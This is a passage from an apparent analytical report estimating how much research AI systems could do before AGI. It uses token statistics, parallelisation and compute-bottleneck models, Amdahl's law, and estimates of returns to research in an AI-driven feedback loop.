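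The totals include both the tokens that models read and the tokens they write. This inflates the work of agents most, because an agent may reread its whole record before each new step. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the record grows to 100,000 tokens. But the agent reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, so the provider may count about 5 million, or 50 times as many.

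Even the tokens that models write are an inconsistent measure of work. A token from a small, cheap model counts as much as one from the best model available. CNA adds that models split the same text differently, and that a model trained mostly on English breaks other languages into more pieces. Such a model would appear to do more work writing a text in Tamil than writing the same text in English.

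Google also publishes a narrower figure that is closer to research, the number of tokens processed by its internal AI developer tools. Pichai says this rose from half a trillion a day in March 2026 to more than 3 trillion by May. Most of this work is presumably software engineering, much of it for products rather than research. The table converts 3 trillion tokens a day into labour under four sets of assumptions.

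| Tokens per working day of human labour | Share of tokens that are new text | Researcher-years per year |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (speed of thought) | All | 18 million |
| 500,000 (AI research tasks) | All | 9 million |
| 500,000 (AI research tasks) | 1 in 50 | 175,000 |
| 8 million (hardest case for software tasks) | 1 in 50 | 11,000 |

The top row would mean that Google's developer tools do more work than all the researchers in the world. The bottom row would mean they do as much work as a large engineering department, which is far easier to believe. The two rows differ by a factor of about 1,600, and the share of new text is only an illustration from the agent example. We therefore can't use token counts to measure how much research AI does now, but they show that developers could supply an enormous amount of labour if their models were good enough.

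Growth in token volumes is also an imperfect test of the 25-fold rate. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports that China's daily total rose from roughly 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, which is more than 25-fold a year. Google's monthly total grew almost 50-fold in the year to May 2025 and about sevenfold in the year after. Much of this growth came from new users and longer tasks, and it can't continue at that pace once most people and companies use AI heavily. But token totals don't capture improvements in the models, so a sevenfold rise in tokens could be a much larger rise in labour if each token came from a more capable system.

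If the starting figure in the worked example is too high by a factor of 100, AI systems would supply 79,000 researcher-years in the first year instead of 7.9 million. The last table shows how long AI systems would take to match 270 million researcher-years from either starting point.

| Yearly growth in AI labour | Starting at 7.9 million | Starting at 79,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 years | 3,400 years |
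| 2.5-fold (more computing power only) | 4.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 5-fold (the conservative case) | 3.1 years | 5.9 years |
| 7.5-fold (threefold software gains) | 2.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 25-fold | 2.1 years | 3.5 years |

If the starting figure is a hundred times too high, the result is delayed by 17 months at 25-fold annual growth and by five years at 2.5-fold annual growth. Either delay could determine whether the total passes 270 million before AGI.

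## Why more labour does not bring research in proportion

The totals in the last section measure research input. The amount of research this input would produce depends on *c*, the output of AI labour relative to that of the same amount of human labour. To see how *c* changes with the size of the workforce, suppose AI researchers are exactly as good as today's human researchers and only their number grows.

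### Working in parallel

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that duplicating research effort, unlike duplicating a car factory, does not guarantee twice the output, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine their results.

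Some steps also have to follow others. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next.

Economists often model this penalty by assuming that the speed of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, λ. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed.

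The choice of λ makes a huge difference when the AI workforce is large. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional company runs 330,000 superhuman AI researchers at 57 times human speed in October 2027. That month they do 330,000 × 57 / 12, or about 1.6 million, person-years of work, which would take a team of 100 people more than 15,000 years.

But the company has 3,300 times as many researchers as the team of 100, and they all work at once. If the extra researchers make research only 50 times as fast, the month's work equals 50 × 57 / 12 years of the team's work, or just under 250 years. The 57-fold speed needs no such reduction, because it also shortens steps that must be done one after another. The table shows the result for other values of λ.

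| λ | Speed-up from 3,300 times as many researchers | One month's work, in years for a team of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 | 15,700 |
| 0.7 | 290 | 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 270 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 54 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 |

The penalty also applies to humans, which makes the claim harder to satisfy than it looks. If λ is 0.5, a workforce that grows by 4.4 per cent a year increases its output by only 2.2 per cent a year. All earlier research then equals about 45 years of output at the present pace, instead of 23. To produce that much in one year, the world would need 45², or about 2,100, times as many researchers as it has now. That is 25 billion, compared with 270 million if there were no penalty. (This still ignores the tendency of discoveries to get harder over time.)

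Doing the work over five years would take only about a billion researchers, or 5 billion researcher-years. The same amount of labour therefore produces more research when it is spread over a longer time. But most AI labour would probably come in the last year or so before AGI, when the penalty for adding labour quickly would be largest.

Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI research. Chan and colleagues use 1.4, the average of central estimates for three subfields. Taken literally, this means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe for more than a small team. The estimates may be too high because computing power was also growing quickly during the period they cover, so some of the progress may have come from better-equipped experiments rather than more researchers.

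AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of training, and copies can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of one model also share its blind spots. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

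He also thinks an exponent overstates what very large workforces can do. Any λ above zero would imply that enough engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. He proposes a ceiling instead, set by the tools for dividing up and recombining work. Better tools raise the ceiling, but developing them is itself research. He suggests finding the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

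### Experiments and computing power

If a company gets a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each researcher has at most a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

How much a lack of compute holds back research depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if researchers can make up for a lack of compute by thinking harder, for instance by designing smaller experiments or dropping bad ideas before testing them. They are complements if each new idea needs its own large test, however clever the researchers are.

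Economists often describe both cases with a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) production function:

*Y* = [*α* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the speed of progress, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is labour and *α* sets the relative importance of the two inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and progress can't exceed a certain speed without more compute. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no such limit. The table shows how much faster progress becomes with more labour when compute is fixed and *α* is 0.5.

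| *ρ* | σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 330 | No limit |

The values of σ in the first and last rows are close to the only two direct estimates for leading AI companies, which both come from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They estimate σ at 2.58 in their basic model and −0.10 in a second model. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So a thousand times as much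 labour would make progress either about 330 times as fast or no faster, depending on the model.

The two models conflict because they measure compute differently. The basic model counts raw computing power. As computing power became much cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their costs, which is what happens when compute can replace labour. The second model counts experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers needed large experiments.

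Whitfill and Wu are cautious about both results. They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and pieced together some of the wages from job adverts and salary websites. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption especially weakens the second model, because it fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, one of the two inputs the model is meant to compare.

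Later work has not settled the question, and in September 2026 Chan and colleagues still described the evidence as mixed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a middle case in which σ is 1 and compute has about twice the weight of labour. This case has no hard limit, but 1,000 times as much labour makes progress only ten times as fast. The paper's proposals include giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress, which would be much more informative than another regression on a few companies' accounts.

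Sceptics often use estimates of *ρ* from other industries, which usually lie between about −1.2 and −0.15. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that these are a poor guide to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and an AI workforce could change it many thousandfold. Given time, companies reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, so long-run estimates tend to be closer to zero. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips.

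That last point is weaker if only large experiments count. More efficient algorithms also increase the effective size of the largest models, so the number of experiments at that scale doesn't rise. Forethought replies that this number has fallen a great deal over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which σ is zero, but weaker evidence about a world with fixed compute, since researchers in that decade kept getting access to larger experiments.

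Some improvements also show up only at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when developers have a lot of training compute but fairly small ones when they have little. A company that tested only small models could have missed much of its value.

Forethought's best guess is that *ρ* lies between −0.2 and 0. For that range, the table gives a speed-up of 10 to 32 times from a thousandfold rise in labour. This is only 1 to 3 per cent of the speed-up there would be if research rose in proportion to labour.

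### The work that AI can't do

Suppose a project takes a year and AI can do a fraction *f* of the work *S* times as fast as people. That part now takes *f*/*S* years. The rest still takes 1 − *f* years, so the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*)

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the law to science. If AI does 40 per cent of the work 90 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 65 per cent faster.

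If AI does 90 per cent of a project's work ten times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that share 100 times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 10 per cent would still take a tenth of the original time, so the speed-up could never exceed 10. This limit rises only if AI can do more of the work, so running more copies of the same AI doesn't raise it.

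To fit 23 years of research at the present pace into one year, AI would have to do at least 96 per cent of the work, measured by the time people now spend on it. To fit it into five years, AI would have to do at least 78 per cent. These figures assume that people spend no extra time supervising the AI. If AI did 90 per cent of the work, research could go at most 10 times as fast. If people then spent a tenth as long checking that work as they used to spend doing it, the limit would fall to 5.3 times.

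Amdahl's law is too strict in assuming that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. A biologist with unlimited free data analysis would probably analyse each experiment in far more ways and learn more from it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this by treating research tasks as complements that can partly replace each other. In a model of this kind, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI that can do 90 per cent of them could speed up research by up to 100 times, compared with ten times under Amdahl's law.

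In the same paper's model, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero. The limit that Amdahl's law sets on the speedup depends on how fast this share shrinks. If the share halves with every doubling of the technology, the limit doubles each time. If halving the share takes ten doublings, people remain a bottleneck for much longer.

There is little evidence on which research tasks will resist automation. A common candidate is research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing and which results to trust. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives AI's lack of taste as an example of how human labour could remain the bottleneck. But taste may be easier to automate than it seemed a few years ago. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can in some situations predict better than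 human experts which research ideas will work.

### Waiting for results

Some work takes time however many researchers are available. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important case in AI research, since a run for a leading model can take three months or more. An AI researcher thinking at 57 times human speed would experience about 14 years in that time. It could spend some of those years on other projects, but it couldn't learn the result of the run any sooner.

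Developers can avoid part of the wait by improving an existing model after its main training or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

The waits are longer outside computing. A trial to test whether a drug prevents deaths over five years takes at least five years. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and a mistake in an engineered organism may not show up for weeks or months.

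Long waits limit how quickly results can build on each other more than they limit the number of results. With enough patients and hospitals, scientists could finish a thousand five-year trials in five years by running them all at once, but five trials that each depend on the last would take at least 25 years. Research also counts towards the claim only if it is finished before AGI. If AGI arrives in 2030, a five-year trial that begins in 2028 would finish too late.

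Optimists hope that simulations will replace many of these experiments. One proposal is for AI systems to do the equivalent of 100 to 200 years of human work on theory and software, until they can model whole organisms accurately. An objection is that more thinking can't always make up for missing data. A rainfall model trained only on British weather would probably do badly in the United States, even if its developers had another century to study the British data.

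### Do the limits dominate?

Ege Erdil, who in 2025 expected it to take about 20 years to automate all remote work, argues that experiments and data would hold back an enormous AI workforce, and that the most important software improvements often work only at large scale. He also expects AI labour itself to be slower and more expensive than people assume. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but by his estimate only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at long tasks that involve many actions. If the hardest parts of research are long tasks of this kind, the first AI researchers may not be much faster than people.

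Nathan Lambert makes a related case in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 response to *AI 2027*. In his account, researchers spend much of their time looking through data, building intuitions and launching large experiments on a hunch, while AI systems are better suited to quick trial and error on narrow measures such as a benchmark score. Such trial and error helps to improve a model, he argues, but it wouldn't have led anyone to train GPT-3. His example is the Tülu 3 project, where a small dataset meant to teach a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that researchers could not have reached through steady optimisation.

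Lambert also doubts that companies would let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of scarce compute. He says most of that compute goes towards fairly predictable improvements to the next model.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that Lambert's objections apply mainly to AI systems that can code but can't do the rest of a researcher's job. *AI 2027* gives such systems only a fivefold speed-up, and Greenblatt guesses about threefold. The much larger speed-ups in *AI 2027* come later, from AI systems that beat humans at all AI research, including the messy parts. On compute, Greenblatt pointed to the rapid yearly fall in the cost of running models. If AI researchers could bring those savings forward, they would quickly cover the cost of the chips used.

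In Greenblatt's summary of the scenario, the company uses a fifth of its compute to run 200,000 AI researchers at 40 times human speed, the equivalent of 8 million people, and AI progress becomes 25 times as fast. For a company with 4,000 human researchers, that would be 2,000 times as much labour for a 25-fold speed-up. The speed-up is therefore about one-eightieth of what it would be if progress rose in proportion to labour, even in a scenario that Greenblatt considers more aggressive than his own median view.

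Greenblatt's case is stronger because AI workers could be faster and better as well as more numerous. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine an AI company with fewer researchers and much less time than today's companies, but the same total compute. It might have 500 million chips for a week, while an ordinary company has 10 million for a year. If the rushed company would make much less progress, they argue, a company with 200,000 chips for 50 years and an army of automated researchers should make much more.

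The comparison has two problems. A training run doesn't go 50 times faster on 50 times as many chips, because the chips have to exchange data, so the rushed company would do badly even with excellent staff. Also, if labour and compute are complements, removing researchers could slow research a lot while adding them speeds it up very little.

The second problem requires a coincidence, since today's companies would have to be right at the point where extra labour stops helping. Compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without any obvious point at which it stopped being useful. But a commenter on the thought experiment *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* objects that the number of large experiments did not grow over that period, and that compute might well have stopped helping if nobody had been allowed to run anything larger than 2012's models.

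The quality of researchers probably matters more than their number. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its typical one. The survey is very small, but it is plausible that better researchers speed up progress by wasting fewer experiments.

The two camps' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Erdil gave about a 10 per cent chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade while compute at most doubled. Forethought gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a more extreme acceleration.

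### Mathematics, AI research and biology

Jones writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that how much AI can speed up a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The fields differ most in the strength of their bottlenecks. The table applies Amdahl's law to three fields, using rough guesses for the share of a project's time spent on work that AI could shorten.

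| Field | Main need besides thinking | Typical wait for a result | Time AI could shorten (guess) | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checking proofs | Seconds to months | 95% | 20 |
| AI R&D | Compute for experiments | Minutes to months | 70% | 3.3 |
| Biology | Laboratories, animals, patients | Days to years | 30% | 1.4 |

Mathematicians rarely need experiments, and software can check a proof once someone has written it in a formal language. A large AI workforce could therefore work on thousands of open problems at once without waiting for equipment. It would still duplicate work, and some theorems depend on ideas nobody has had yet. People would also need time to understand the results and decide which matter, although the AI workforce could continue without waiting for people to do so.

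The guess for AI R&D is the least certain. A company that changed nothing about how it runs experiments might get only the threefold speed-up in the table. But AI researchers could spend less time waiting by shrinking experiments, stopping failed ones early and finding more efficient training methods. They can also quickly test whether a change worked, which gives them steady feedback to learn from. This is why estimates for the field range from almost no acceleration to 25-fold or more.

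Chan and colleagues note that feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive. AI can read the literature, choose better experiments and analyse the results, and better choices could help a lot when each experiment takes a year. But if AGI arrives only a few years after AI becomes a capable researcher, much of AI's contribution to biology before then may be well-designed experiments that nobody has had time to finish.

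## Whether the acceleration compounds before AGI arrives

The last section mostly varied the number of AI researchers and kept their quality fixed. But AI R&D also produces more and better research labour. A better training method gives a company more capable AI researchers, or lets it run more of them on the same chips, and they then look for the next improvement. If each round makes the next one faster, far more research could happen in a few years before AGI than today's pace suggests.

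Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI does all AI R&D, the AI workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

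### Ideas get harder to find

In most fields, progress per researcher falls over time, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors documented in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

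Suppose 100 researchers double the efficiency of a technology in one year, and it takes 200 researchers to double it again the next year. Progress is steady, but each researcher now achieves half as much. A field in this position has to keep hiring to avoid slowing down.

Cunningham and colleagues report that, in historical estimates for software and AI algorithms, progress slows if the research workforce stays the same size. If that pattern holds, progress compounds only if better AI adds research labour faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

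### When research speeds itself up

The returns to research effort, *r*, measure this balance. *r* is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software makes the software four times as efficient.

Suppose AI systems do all AI R&D, the stock of chips is fixed and extra researchers don't get in each other's way. If *R* is cumulative research, software efficiency is proportional to *R*^*r*. The number of AI researchers that fit on the chips is proportional to efficiency, and so is the amount of research they do each year. Therefore

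d*R*/d*t* = *k* × *R*^*r*

where *k* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *R* gives the proportional growth rate, *k* × *R*^(*r* − 1). This falls as research accumulates if *r* is below 1, stays the same if *r* is exactly 1 and rises if *r* is above 1.

Each doubling of *R* takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
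|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.3 years | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 7 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.9 | 1 month | 1.3 days | 2.2 years |

Research continues even when *r* is below 1. At an *r* of 0.7, AI systems would do 31 times as much research in the first eight years or so as people had done before them. An *r* above 1 matters most if the claim requires many doublings in a short time.

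### What the estimates of *r* imply

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, estimates *r* from historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill say that the debate rests on data and assumptions that are "shakier than most people realize".

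One weakness is that they measure research labour by counting the people who have published papers in a subfield, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work also helped. This biases the estimate of *r* if the neighbouring field grew at a different rate. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true *r* could be higher.

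A more serious problem is that compute grew rapidly during the period the data cover. In the middle case from the last section, compute has about twice the weight of labour. If that is right and compute stopped growing, extra labour would contribute only about a third as much as the raw estimates imply. An *r* of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the acceleration would fade. Whitfill and Wu found conflicting results on whether labour can replace compute, so this remains possible.

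Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate if compute did not limit it. Averaging the estimates for three subfields, they find that each doubling of software quality would raise the pace of progress by 31 per cent, so each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, their estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

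The first three doublings take over ten of those 17 months, while the ninth takes about two weeks. Because the extreme speeds come only at the end, the whole 17 months contain only as much progress as 3.4 years at today's pace, which is how long the nine doublings would take without any acceleration.

The result is also very sensitive to *r*. Chan and colleagues' averages imply an *r* of about 1.4. If *r* were 1.2 and ideas got harder to find at the same rate as in their calculation, progress would take about two and a half years to reach the tenfold pace. It would take five years if *r* were 1.1 and nine months if *r* were 1.9. If *r* were below 1, progress would never reach it.

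Both the use of *r* to predict an explosion and the 17-month figure assume full automation, with AI systems already doing every part of AI R&D. We can't use either to predict when that will happen or how much research will speed up before then. Chan and colleagues also assume that *r* stays constant and that data don't run short. They accept that *r* must eventually drop below 1, because physical limits constrain how much software can improve. They also accept that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year.

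Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. This is a reasonable reading of the central estimates, but the intervals around them are too wide to treat it as the expected outcome.

### How long one round takes

These formulas treat progress as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately fed back into research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this leaves out the generation time, his term for how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. Similarly, when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, the sound gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because each increase has to reach the microphone before it can cause the next. In AI R&D, a step can take months or years.

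In the continuous model, any *r* above 1 makes research reach infinity by a particular date. Nobody takes the infinity literally, but the model makes growth just before that date look extremely steep. Ord shows that if the generation time has a lower limit, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential.

Infinite growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then think twice as fast and manage the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But making a new chip or training a new model takes some minimum time, and Ord expects the most explosive growth to end when developers can't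 shorten the generation time any further.

Training time is a problem for the last part of Chan and colleagues' calculation. The ninth doubling takes two weeks, but training a leading model takes three months or more. A company that had to train a new model in every round would fall behind that schedule well before the ninth doubling, unless each new model brought several doublings. Rounds that only improve an existing model could be shorter.

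A three-month minimum for each loop would rule out infinite growth, but it would not rule out the 25-fold annual growth that the claim needs. With four rounds a year, each round would have to multiply AI labour by 2.2. Software alone, at a doubling every 4.5 months, already gives a factor of about 1.6 every three months.

### Before AI can do all the work

Ord's model, like the simple case above, includes only AI labour. Humans and AIs will probably both do research for most of the pre-AGI period, and the loop is weaker while people still do essential parts of the work.

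Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures partial automation by the share of cognitive tasks AI can do, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. It defines AGI as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks, including the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's decision about what to try next. This is close to the definition used here.

A task counts as automated only if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. An AI system that writes perfect emails has not automated email if the world can run only one copy. The report measures takeoff speed mainly by the time between AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

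The early part of that transition speeds up research only slightly. By Amdahl's law, AI that does 20 per cent of the work in AI R&D can make that research at most 1.25 times as fast. The limit rises to twice as fast at 50 per cent and ten times as fast at 90 per cent. If the share rose evenly from 20 to 90 per cent over four years, the field could make at most about as much progress as in 12 years without AI. Half of that progress would come in the last year, even though automation would still be incomplete.

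The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses milestones instead of percentages. The first milestone in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) is an "automated coder", which an AI company has reached when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The later milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI as defined here. Between these milestones, AI would write all the code, but people could still be choosing the experiments.

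The forecast relies heavily on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo thinks time horizons double about every four months, and that an automated coder needs to succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person a year. He lowered this requirement from three years because the model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Such a judgement can move the forecast by months even if the trend in time horizons does not change.

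Davidson and three economists modeled AI research on both software and chips, in work that Chan and colleagues cite. Their model shows that sufficiently fast automation in both could in principle produce an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. There are no good data on how fast companies will automate those tasks.

#### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it is now. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

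- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort
- the growth in research effort for a given gain in AI capabilities
- the gain in AI capabilities for a given growth in algorithmic efficiency

They put the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They base the third number on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points, so the third number is about 6.5 in their units. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

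Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Under this model, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have had to be more than ninefold.

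The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a wider survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains average only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain as the gain. Estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5-fold for the initial training of leading models to tenfold for all methods together. Other things being equal, 2.5-fold growth would raise the threshold to 18 per cent and tenfold growth would lower it to 7 per cent. If the threshold were 7 per cent, an actual gain of 9 per cent would mean the acceleration was already sustaining itself. But research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes, because companies now use much more AI labour in research,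 which would raise the threshold again.

In a note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration (METR, 2026). According to the paper, the gain from each point is also probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but the evidence for this is not strong.

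A loop below the threshold still speeds up research. At 9 per cent against a threshold of 15, the loop has 60 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain acceleration on its own. In the simplest version of the model, an outside boost to progress, such as hiring more researchers, would bring a further 60 per cent of the original gain in the next round, 36 per cent in the one after and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. The loop could therefore help AI-accelerated research before AGI exceed all earlier human research, even if AI progress never sustained its own acceleration.

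#### Acceleration that stops short of AGI

Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways the loop could take off without leading quickly to AGI. One is a growth spurt, where AI is good at improving only some parts of AI development, so progress speeds up until the other parts hold it back. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If code already runs at half the maximum speed its chips allow, research can at most double its speed.

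The other is a narrow acceleration. The loop requires AI to be good at AI research, which may depend mainly on skills such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results. AI could improve very quickly at these but slowly at work where success is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities.

The case for the claim is strongest if AI accelerates research in only a few fields, because AI would then do an enormous amount of research while still falling short of AGI. However, most of that research would be in AI, software and mathematics. The acceleration would also have to stay narrow, and AI systems doing that much AI research might well discover how to make AI learn other skills efficiently.

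### Does acceleration add research or bring AGI forward?

Even a powerful feedback loop increases the total research done before AGI only if AGI doesn't arrive correspondingly sooner. Suppose AGI requires a fixed amount of further capabilities research. Speeding up that research with AI brings AGI forward but doesn't change how much of it is done beforehand. Davidson's report makes the related point that, for given training requirements, the more early AI systems speed up AI development, the sooner AGI arrives.

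If AGI instead has to wait for something research can't speed up, such as new power stations, new chip factories or a regulator's permission, faster research doesn't change when AGI arrives. It does increase how much people and AI systems know by then.

The table compares the two cases, using illustrative inputs that don't come from a forecast. Without acceleration, AGI arrives in ten years. With acceleration, capabilities research goes five times as fast from the start. The last column assumes that there are 14 million human researchers now, their number grows by 4.4 per cent a year and AI does not speed up their work in other fields.

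| Case | Years until AGI | Capabilities research before AGI (years at the present pace) | Human research in all fields before AGI (million researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 10 | 10 | 175 |
| Five times as fast, fixed amount | 2 | 10 | 29 |
| Five times as fast, fixed date | 10 | 50 | 175 |

In the fixed-amount case, the acceleration adds no capabilities research and removes about 146 million researcher-years of human work from the pre-AGI period. That is more than half of all the research people had done by 2023. AI systems would have to make up for this lost work with research in other fields within two years, while their developers used much of the available compute to reach AGI.

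In the fixed-amount case, output stays the same, but the AI labour needed to produce it would probably rise, because many researchers working at once are less efficient. If a fivefold speed-up takes 25 times as much labour per year, two years of it use five times as much labour as ten years at the present pace. The input version of the claim could therefore come true even though the extra labour produced no extra knowledge.

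In the fixed-date case, acceleration adds 40 years' worth of capabilities research. Developers could also move AI labour to other work while they wait, including alignment research. The claim about all of science is most likely to be true in this case.

Reality is likely to be a mixture, because algorithms and hardware depend on each other. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a better algorithm helps only if developers have enough training compute to use it. Once algorithms get ahead of the hardware in this example, further algorithmic research doesn't improve capabilities until new chips arrive. AI systems could then do decades' worth of research on algorithms without reaching AGI. They also give a reason to doubt this scenario. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale only because compute was growing, and might look for different ones if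 it stopped.

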